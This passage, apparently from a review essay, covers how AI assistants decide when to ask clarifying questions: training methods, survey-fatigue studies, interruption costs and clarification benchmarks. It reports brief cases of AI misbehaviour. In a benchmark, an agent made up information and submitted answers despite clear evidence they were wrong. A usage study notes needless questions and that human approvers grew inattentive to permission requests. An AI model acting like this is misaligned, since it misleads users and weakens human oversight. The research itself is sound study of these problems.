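All these methods train on simulated users, so a model may learn a stopping point that suits a language model rather than a person. The STaR-GATE model's win rate fell from 72% to 65% when a different model played the user, and peaked at 62% with a third.

Li and colleagues retrained CIGAsk with other simulators. When a seven-billion-parameter simulator replaced GPT-4o, the answer score barely changed, at 0.783. With a three-billion-parameter simulator, it fell to 0.677, and the model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand. The smaller simulator had answered in line with what the user was supposed to want in only one, compared with all eight for the larger. So the method can work with different simulators, provided they answer accurately. Real people misread questions and change their minds, which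 Li and colleagues leave for future work.

The best evidence that such training carries over to people comes from Wu and colleagues, who had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used assistants without this training. The assistant that M R and colleagues trained on simulated users also helped real ones. But neither study isolates the effect of learning when to stop. CollabLLM's suggestions may have helped as much as its timing, and in M R and colleagues' study the participants decided when to stop.

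### A price the user can change

Training a model still requires deciding how much to penalize questions, because the reward always implies a penalty, even if it is zero. Zhang and colleagues' rule for ties implies a tiny penalty. CLEAT sets the penalty at zero unless a test specifies one, although turns are limited, so a question can leave fewer for the task. Lowering CIGAsk's ambiguity bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the share of ambiguous requests the model asked about from 87.3% to 68.1%. A user in a hurry can't change any of these settings after training.

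Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, solve this by putting the price in the prompt. Their model can ask a question, give one answer, or give answers to several readings of the request. Its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt states α and β. If a question would raise expected accuracy by ten points, the model should ask when α is 2 but not when it is 20.

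During training, the researchers varied the two prices and generated many conversations for each request. For each pair of prices, they worked out which sequence of actions did best on average across the different things the user might have meant, and trained the model on examples of it. Averaging matters because a lucky guess would otherwise look like a good decision. The table shows how often the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, asked a question on AmbigQA, compared with two Gemini models that had the prices in their prompts but no special training:

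| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the price of a question rose, while Gemini 3 Flash asked less, so newer models may need less training to follow a stated price. The trained model also handled prices it had not seen in training, asking at rates between those for the nearest prices it had seen.

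The model was worse at choosing which questions to drop. When the penalty for asking rose from 0 to 20, it made the right change in only 45% of the AmbigQA cases where the best decision changed, and in 62% of those on PACIFIC. It could ask only one question per request, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stated penalty would end a longer series of questions at the right point. Someone also still has to set the penalty. Berant and colleagues suggest that an assistant could infer it from a user's feedback, but they haven't tested this.

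### New tasks

A formula for the value of information applies to any task for which the system can estimate the numbers it needs, while a trained model may stop at the right time only in conversations like those it was trained on. CaRT's smaller lead on skin conditions is one sign of this. Huang and colleagues kept two games out of CLEAT's training, and CLEAT still had the highest average score on both. On one, Telepathy, it scored 57.7% and the next best method scored 54.9%, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Both games also came from the same collection as two of the training tasks.

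CIGAsk's results on two other sets of ambiguous questions don't test transfer in this sense, because the researchers trained a new model for each set. They did give the PACIFIC model ordinary trivia and search questions, and it asked for clarification on only 5.6% of the trivia questions and 9.4% of the search questions. It hadn't learned to question everything, but few of those requests needed clarifying, so the result is little evidence of whether it would ask when it should. Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the ambiguity bonus to their own users, partly because annotators' judgments of what is ambiguous may not fit the way everyone phrases things.

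The trained models are also small, with at most nine billion parameters, and larger models may benefit less from this training. On AskMind, CLEAT's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 8.7 points with a four-billion-parameter model to 2.1 with an eight-billion-parameter one. On a companion test, however, the lead stayed at about 2.5 points.

Rare disasters are harder to train for. If one request in 100,000 would lead an assistant to delete somebody's only family photographs, a few thousand training conversations will probably contain no example of it, and even one example would barely change the average score. The developer would have to add such cases deliberately or require approval for every permanent deletion.

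### Inspecting the learned rule

A user can read a limit of three questions or a 90% threshold, but not the weights of a neural network. Liu and colleagues argue that CaRT's written reasons make its decisions more transparent. A doctor could check a statement such as "the patient has not yet mentioned any medication". But GPT-4o wrote the training examples after being told the right decision, so the model learned to write plausible reasons for a decision. The researchers didn't test whether those reasons determine the decision.

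CLEAT's controller is easier to check because it predicts a numerical value for every candidate question. A developer can see that it values asking about the travel date at 0.2 and the airline at zero, and compare these predictions with what happens when the agent asks. Raising the cutoff above zero would make the controller ask less, but the agent could still ask its own questions after the controller lets it carry on. When Huang and colleagues removed the controller after training, the agent still scored 59.5% on the travel task, so most of what it had learned was in its own weights, which have no cutoff to adjust.

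## What questions cost the people who answer them

Even a model that follows a stated penalty per question, like Berant and colleagues', needs somebody to choose the penalty. A limit of three questions also implies a penalty, because it treats the third question as worth asking but not the fourth. Researchers have studied the burden of questions for decades, mostly in surveys, where tired people give up, skip questions or stop thinking about their answers. They have rarely assigned this burden a value, but their experiments show when it grows and how much it damages the answers.

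### Long questionnaires

Expecting a long series of questions can deter people from starting. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Galesic and Bosnjak told people a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, 75%, 65% and 62% started it, respectively. An assistant that displays "question 1 of 10" could lose some users in the same way, although someone booking a flight has more reason to continue than a survey volunteer.

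In their own experiment, Hanson and colleagues sent 4,000 Austrian households either a long or a short version of the European Social Survey, chosen at random. The long version had 274 questions and was advertised as taking 50 minutes, while the short one had 182 and was advertised as taking 35. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one. The extra length made no other measurable difference. With either version, about one in eight people who answered online gave up partway through. Of 121 questions that appeared in both, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, and their answers were no more uniform in the long version.

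This suggests that another 15 minutes does little harm to people who are willing to spend 35. We can learn little from it about the first 35 minutes, because both versions would have put off anyone who dislikes long questionnaires. Everyone got €5 with the invitation, and those who finished got a voucher for €10 or €25. People will evidently put up with longer surveys than they say they want, at least for money, since members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne (2020) that a survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes, and at most 20 to 28.

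Moving the same questions to a different place in a survey is a more direct test of fatigue. *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length* (Peytchev and Peytcheva, 2017) analysed a web survey in which six questions about diet and exercise were randomly placed an average of either 2.7 or 10.2 minutes after the start. The 732 people in the analysis rated, for example, their vegetable eating on a scale from much less than they should to much more.

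Such answers should help to predict body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. Early answers explained 25% of the variation in body mass index and late answers only 17%, so seven and a half minutes of other questions removed about a third of their predictive power. Later in the survey, people also seemed less likely to notice that one question was about an unhealthy habit, eating sweets. The correlation between eating vegetables and eating sweets, which should be negative, weakened from −0.29 to −0.15.

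All six average ratings were lower when the questions came late, by as much as 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Fatigue may not be the only cause. Carelessness would be more likely to scatter the answers than to lower all the averages, so the earlier questions may have changed how people judged their own habits.

As a remedy, Peytchev and Peytcheva propose asking each person only some of the questions, early on, and estimating the missing answers statistically. They simulated this by deleting the answers of a random third of the early group and filling them in. The average ratings were then off by 0.06 points, compared with 0.39 when the questions were asked late. But the completed data explained just 18% of the variation in body mass index, hardly more than the late answers did, though a different way of filling the gaps raised this to 22%. Similarly, an assistant that fills gaps from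 earlier users' preferences could guess well for the average traveller but much less well for the one it is serving.

Answers also get worse in much longer interviews. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, varied the order of the sections in interviews of about two and a half hours with some 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi. For each extra hour into the interview, people listed 26–64% fewer items when asked open questions, such as which transfers they had given to others. When the interviewer went through a fixed list, such as 35 foods, people were 10–19% more likely to report nothing for an item. Recorded food spending fell by 25% per hour. These hourly figures are extrapolations, because changing the order moved a section by about half an hour at most.

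The gap between open questions and lists matters for assistants, although differences in topic may explain part of it. An open question such as "Anything else I should know?" usually comes at the end, when people may be least willing to search their memory. Even apart from timing, the students in Bond and colleagues' study overlooked important objectives when asked an open question.

People might give fewer answers because they are tired, or because they have learned that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. Jeong and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart using phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes with people who had already been through several rounds and knew the pattern. These people still gave fewer answers as the call went on, which points to tiredness, since people who were dodging follow-ups would have done so from the start of each call. The size of the effect varies across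 experiments. Jeong and colleagues cite one with Kenyan farmers that found no effect of a question's position, and a phone survey in Ethiopia in which 15 more minutes reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8–17%.

At a rate of 25% an hour, people's answers would lose less than 1% of their detail over a two-minute exchange with an assistant. Even at the much steeper rate in Peytchev and Peytcheva's survey, they would lose roughly a tenth. Fatigue of this kind is therefore a small problem when an assistant asks three questions about a flight, but it is a serious one in a long interview before a house purchase.

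### Repeated choices

Assistants often ask people to choose between options, such as a cheap flight and a direct one. Economists do the same in choice experiments, where each person makes a series of choices and the researchers infer how much that person values time, money or safety. In the standard model, the chance that somebody picks the better of two options is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × d))

where d is how much better that option is for them and α measures how closely their choices follow their preferences. If α × d is 2.2, they pick the better option 90% of the time. If boredom halves α, they pick it only 75% of the time. In the London example, this would reduce the value of asking "cheap or direct?" from 12 to 3, which is less than the question's cost of 5.

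Since 1994, researchers have disagreed about whether α really falls. That year, Bradley and Daly found a significant drop over a series of up to 16 choices. Researchers have cited that result as a reason to keep choice experiments short, although it came from a single dataset. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed five transport studies from several countries, with 8 to 16 choices per person. Each person saw the choices in a random order, so a run of hard choices at the end could not be mistaken for fatigue.

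None of the five studies showed a steady decline, and some showed improvement. In one sample of 1,110 people choosing between toll and free lanes in Atlanta, choices became more consistent, especially after the fourth. In a Danish study, the first choice was the least informative for the 1,725 people who were not commuting. They tended so strongly to pick the option on the left that their first answers showed no significant effect of travel time, but this tendency weakened rapidly in later choices.

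Earlier research reviewed by Hess and colleagues had mixed results. In one experiment, people's choices became more consistent over the first nine tasks and less consistent after that. In another, quality declined among online respondents but not postal ones. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that errors and drop-outs increase at around 20 comparisons or more. It also warns that the first few answers can be unusually noisy and suggests practice questions.

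One-step lookahead can also fail when the first answer is noisy. Suppose the user's first answer is right 75% of the time and the second 90%, because by then the user understands the trade-off. On its own, the first question is worth only 3, so an assistant that looks one step ahead books without asking. But asking it, then asking again if the reply is "direct", is worth about 4 more than booking at once, after subtracting the burden of answering.

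It can be hard to tell a tired person from one who is working out what they want. *Balancing the rota* describes an experiment in which nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger as they went on, while their views on pay and night work stayed about the same. They may have realised how much weekends mattered to them, or started to skim for the word "weekend" and ignore the rest. An assistant that saw the same change would not know whether to trust the later answers more or less than the earlier ones.

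Averages may also hide large differences between people. In a field study by Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, most people's preferences stayed stable throughout, and learning and fatigue may have affected only a small subset. If so, a question limit that suits the average user is too low for most people and too high for a few.

Later choices take much less time than the first. In *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, more than 6,600 people compared health states in one of eight versions of a questionnaire. The median time was between 72 and 120 seconds for the first choice, 13 to 21 seconds for the second and 10 to 15 seconds for the thirteenth. Measured by time alone, the second question was about a fifth as burdensome as the first. We can't tell from the times alone how much of the speed came from practice and how much from carelessness.

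These results favour longer exchanges than many designers would try, but the participants had agreed to answer a series of questions and were often paid for it. Someone who asks for a flight has not agreed to that, and may resent the fifth question even if they can answer it.

### The moment of the interruption

Someone taking a survey is already paying attention to it, while an assistant that works in the background has to draw the person's attention away from something else. Completion time and quality are poor measures of how this affects people. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They made up for the interruptions by working faster, but experienced more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

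The context of the interruption made no difference in this experiment, so a question may be stressful even when it concerns the work at hand. Two personality traits, openness to experience and a need for personal structure, predicted how much the interruptions disrupted people.

The effect of an interruption also depends on when it comes. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey modelled how people divide a task into steps and used the models to predict when mental load would be high or low. They then interrupted people at different moments and found that the timing affected both people's emotional state and how favourably they judged the interruption. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that the gap between two tasks should be a good time to interrupt because people have just freed up the attention that the first task needed and have not yet committed it to the next. Powers (2019),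 in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, notes that interruptions can be beneficial, depending partly on their timing.

A user who has just sent a request is at such a gap, so an immediate question should be relatively easy to bear. The same question 20 minutes later may interrupt a meeting or a difficult paragraph. This suggests counting the cost of the interruption separately from the cost of answering. Suppose the interruption costs 4 and each answer costs 1. A single question then costs 5, as in the London example. Three questions asked together cost 7, but three asked at separate times cost 15. A system that assigns a cost of 5 to every question will ask too few questions when it already has the user's attention.

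Hanson and colleagues cite an experiment that split a 30-minute questionnaire into two 15-minute parts to reduce the burden on respondents. The single long version got a higher response rate than the two parts combined.

### Good questions, poor questions and automatic replies

Two questions that take equally long to answer can leave people with very different feelings about the assistant. According to research that Zheng and colleagues review, high-quality clarifying questions in web search lead people to explore in more depth and search more successfully, while low-quality ones hinder the search. A poor question wastes the user's time, and it can also send the search in the wrong direction or make the user doubt that the system understood the request.

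The same review says that when conversational agents interview people, questions that draw out richer information may take more effort to answer. M R and colleagues' trained assistant asked longer but better questions. A fixed penalty per question would have missed the extra reading and writing these required, while penalizing by word count would have missed their benefit.

Good questions may hardly feel like a burden. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write 54 candidate questions, and two researchers chose the best 18, each offering two options with a benefit and a drawback. Participants rated the questions between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. However, they answered just two questions per decision, all of them relevant, and few assistants have people to screen their questions first.

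Requests that nearly always get the same answer are at the other extreme. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request per session with a dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests they still pay attention when a question gives them something to decide.

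### Feeling understood and checking less

A question that people are happy to answer can still have a downside they don't notice. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which people who had answered clarifying questions liked the assistant better but checked recommendations less carefully.

The study was designed so that the questions were not about the faults. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open. The smart lock, for instance, had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the participant would rather install it or have someone else do it. A faulty recommendation matched the participant's answer but broke the requirement, such as a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

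The table gives the main differences. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The researchers reported the first three effect sizes, and the others are calculated from their published averages and spreads.

| Average per participant | No questions | Two questions | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
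| Time reading a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | −0.54 |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | −0.42 |
| Recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Confidence in using it unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | About 0.3 |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | About 0.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | About 0.3 |
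| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | About −0.4 |

Answering questions had some benefit. Participants accepted 76% of the correct recommendations after answering questions, compared with 61% without, and they made fewer requests for changes based on personal taste. But they also spent less time on recommendations, whether or not these contained a fault.

The evidence is weaker on whether people became worse at spotting faults. Participants who had answered questions named the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for other participants. They later said they had noticed it in 40% of cases, compared with 50%. Both differences could be due to chance, as could a small drop in how often people opened the sources behind a recommendation. Trust in the assistant was about the same in both groups, so people seem to have concluded only that this particular job was done.

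Comparing parts of the same recommendation gives a clearer answer. Participants named the fault 23% of the time when it was in a part that a question had covered and 37% of the time when it was in the part that no question had covered, a difference too large to put down to chance. People who said they had suspected a problem without identifying it still accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of cases, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing.

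Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel they have settled the matter, or a paragraph that follows their stated preference may look right to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant followed people's answers in the parts it had asked about and chose at random in the rest. Giving some people a recommendation that matched their preferences without asking them anything would show how much the conversation itself contributes.

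This hidden cost depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of its recommendations are faulty. Users who answer no questions accept 39% of those unchanged, so 3.9% of all recommendations are faulty and get through. With two questions, the figure rises to 5.2%. If each fault that gets through loses 60, as the wrong flight does in the London example, the reduced checking costs about 0.8 for the two questions together, which is small compared with their price of 5 each. If each fault loses 600, it costs about 8.

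That calculation holds the number of faults constant, as the experiment did. Outside the laboratory, clarifying questions should prevent some mistakes. If the two questions lowered the share of faulty recommendations from 10% to below 7.5%, people would miss fewer faults than before, even though they checked less.

People spending their own money may check more carefully than these participants did. But the faults were easy to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the sources, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment.

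### Can one price cover every question?

When somebody who has just made a request is asked a handful of short questions, treating each question as equally burdensome is a reasonable approximation. Hess and colleagues found no general decline in answer quality over 8 to 16 choices, and response times in the health questionnaire changed little after the second choice. The case for a low fixed limit rests partly on the idea that the tenth question is far more annoying than the first. This evidence gives that idea little support but doesn't refute it, because people can keep giving good answers while getting increasingly irritated.

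Assuming a constant cost per question is much harder to defend across different moments and people. The cost of the first question in an exchange should include the interruption, and it should be higher when the user is busy with something else. Personality affects how disruptive interruptions are, and fatigue may affect only a minority of people. A developer could start with an average cost and adjust it for each user, for example by raising it when their replies become shorter or slower. These signals are ambiguous, though, because a short reply may also mean that the question was easy.

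In a long exchange, the drop in answer quality may matter more than the rising cost of each question. Suppose fatigue raises the cost of a question from 5 to 8 and lowers the reliability of the answer from 90% to 75%. In the London example, the net value of asking then falls from 7 to −5, and three quarters of that fall comes from the less reliable answer. A system that accounts for the rising cost but treats every answer as equally reliable will still ask too many questions, and it will be too confident in the answers. It could give later answers less weight, or repeat an early question in different words to check whether the answer has changed.

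The time it takes to answer a question sets a minimum cost. A question that takes 15 seconds to answer costs 5p for somebody whose time is worth £12 an hour. If the wrong flight would lose the traveller £60, the first question in the London example is worth £12, or 240 times as much. If time were the only cost, assistants should ask far more questions than anybody would tolerate. Most of the cost must therefore come from interruption, irritation and lost attention, which have no standard price.

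The missing number is how much people would pay to avoid one more question while an assistant is doing a real job for them. A travel company could measure this by offering users randomly chosen discounts, from nothing to £2, for answering another question before the booking goes ahead. If half of its users would answer a fifth question only for 60p or more, then 60p is the typical cost of a fifth question. The answers would have to leave the booking unchanged, because otherwise people would also weigh the benefit of answering. Irrelevant questions probably annoy people more than useful ones, so the result would be closer to an upper limit on the cost of a useful question.

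The company could vary how many questions came before the offer, and whether the offer arrived straight after the request or 20 minutes later, to see how the price changes with fatigue and timing. But a discount can't measure the value of checks that people don't realise they have stopped making. To measure that, the company would have to put a mistake into some draft bookings, count how many users caught it after answering zero, two or five questions, and correct it before payment.

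## How often assistants ask, and whether they notice what is missing

Whether assistants should ask more or less than they do now depends on how often they ask and whether they pick the right moments. Logs of real use show only how often assistants ask, because they don't record the questions an assistant should have asked but didn't. In a test, researchers know what they removed from each request, so they can also count the missed questions, but the user is usually simulated by a program.

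### Half a million coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of data from real use. It covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than interruptions as tasks got harder.

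Some retellings combine these comparisons and report only that Claude asks questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it. That may also be true on the most complex tasks. CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, posted a copy of Anthropic's summary that includes this claim. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on those tasks, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

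Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
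| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight stops was due to a vague or incomplete request. The largest group was to ask for a preference, and 23% were to ask for access or approval, which an agent may need even when it is sure what the user wants. Claude probably should have asked a question before some of the interruptions in the top row. Others may concern things that nobody would have thought to mention until they saw the work.

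Anthropic interprets Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also contain more decisions. An agent that asked about one decision in 50, chosen at random, would ask in 2% of turns with one decision and 18% of turns with ten. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts, may affect the figures. Claude did all the classifying, and the researchers couldn't check the sessions by hand because of privacy rules. The data also come from a single product, used overwhelmingly for software.

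### People ask more than models did

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed three collections of conversation logs, including WildChat and Bing Chat. Models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and one sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Early misunderstandings in a conversation predicted later breakdowns.

An earlier study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), had GPT-3.5 simulate one side of conversations between people. In one set of conversations, it asked for clarification 84.8% less often than the people had. On average, its choices of when to ask matched people's hardly more often than they would have by chance.

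These results fit the idea that the usual training discourages questions, but they don't prove that the models asked too little. A person helping someone by chat types slowly and may ask a question to avoid writing a long answer that misses the point, while a model can write an answer in seconds and let the user correct it. The people in these conversations may not have asked the ideal number of questions either, and all of the models are now old.

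### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model might fail to ask because it doesn't see that a request is ambiguous, or it might see the ambiguity and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two failures. They took 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. One was about who played Annie, a role with different actresses in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. They gave each question to ten models twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was ambiguous.

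| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The paper's main finding is the gap between the first column and the last. Most of the models called most of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when a prompt raised the issue, but they almost never asked about them. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to express doubt because training rewards direct answers.

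The middle column weakens the claim that the models had detected the ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for 654 of the 1,000 questions, and 66% of those would be ambiguous, compared with 57.5% if the questions were picked at random. It even called 52% of the questions ambiguous after annotators had rewritten them to have only one reading. A model asked to look for ambiguity will often report some, so part of what looks like hidden knowledge is a tendency to answer yes.

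Su and Cardie also attached relevant Wikipedia passages to the questions. This improved the answers, but the models asked the user questions even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked 2.4% of the time, down from 4.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked 0.3% of the time, down from 2.3%. GPT-4o also recognised ambiguity less often with the passages, 62.4% of the time instead of 80.3%. Su and Cardie think the models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. An assistant with access to a search engine and the user's inbox could make the same mistake if it found a page of flight times and didn't ask which London the user meant.

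The prompt told the models to answer, which may have discouraged questions. A response that listed several possible answers counted as a direct answer. The models are also old, though the exact age of the two Claude models is unclear because the paper calls them 3.5 in most places and 4.5 in one table.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

Su and Cardie's questions were ambiguous from the start, but an agent often can't tell what is missing until it has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test around such gaps. They took 300 tasks that leading models could mostly do, half programming and half database queries, and had specialists remove several facts from each, make them ambiguous or contradict them. One query must count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another task requires statistics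 about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Trinh and colleagues call each gap a blocker. Tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, and an agent has to resolve all of them to complete the task. Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching. The agent can ask a simulated human questions. The simulated human supplies the missing fact if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

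The test scores the questions in three ways:

- Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
- Blocker recall is the share of the blockers that the agent's questions resolve.
- Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three of four blockers has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is about 15%. The measure does not depend on the stakes, so a wasted question counts the same whether the task is trivial or expensive.

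The next table shows the results for four models from early 2026. Success means completing the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Success with all facts given | Success when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
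| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

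The success rates make it seem as if the models missed more than they did, because a task fails if even one blocker is unresolved. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt, and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three independent attempts. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks.

An agent can also ask too many questions and still miss what it needs to know. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per programming task, more than the average of 3.6 blockers. But only about 1.2 of those questions addressed a blocker, so about 3.5 were useless and 2.3 blockers remained unresolved. GPT-5.3-Codex asked just 1.5 questions per task and left 2.7 blockers unresolved. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent asks enough. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues tested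 CLEAT, they found that methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

Most of the blockers were invisible at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database request and ask questions but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An assistant that asked all its questions before starting work, as some research assistants do, would have missed most of the blockers no matter how many questions it could ask.

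Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly reasoned from wrong beliefs and showed no sign of noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 more often realised that something was wrong. On database tasks, 20 of its failures with the asking tool available involved pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. In eight of those, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Eight cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an agent can notice a problem and still not ask, even when somebody is available to answer.

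### Training an agent to find the gaps

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of each kind.

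Precision, recall and task success all rose on new tasks of the kind the model had trained on and, by less, on the other kind. The model can't simply have learned to ask more, because that alone would not have improved precision. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The improvement on the other kind of task supports this, but both kinds used the same asking tool and the same style of blocker, so the model may partly have learned to do well on this particular test. The sample was also small, at thirty tasks.

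The reward penalizes useless questions only lightly. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new one earns 0.55 in total, and a miss loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. A user who had to answer five or six useless questions for each useful one would probably set a larger penalty.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models do much better on this test. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* keeps a public leaderboard, and in early December 2026 it included these scores, which appear to be the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts:

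| Developer | Model from early 2026 | Score | Model from late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 9.7 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 | Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 |

The paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is therefore out of date. The size of the improvement is less certain. Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 24% of all tasks, so leaderboard scores are comparable only with each other. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and later models may have seen some of them in training. The ranking also doesn't show how many useless questions the new models ask.

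Agents in this test are told to ask when they meet something they can't resolve. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and required agents to clarify critical details before writing any software. The 100 tasks came from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Each agent questioned a simulated client, decided for itself when to stop, and then answered about five questions on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna 71.8%, with half marks for partial answers.

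Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 2.8–6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained to them. An agent that stops asking questions once it has a reply to everything can therefore still stop too early. Reading its understanding back to the client might catch some of these errors.

Agents ask much less when nobody has told them to. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions were in information-finding tasks, where GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer.

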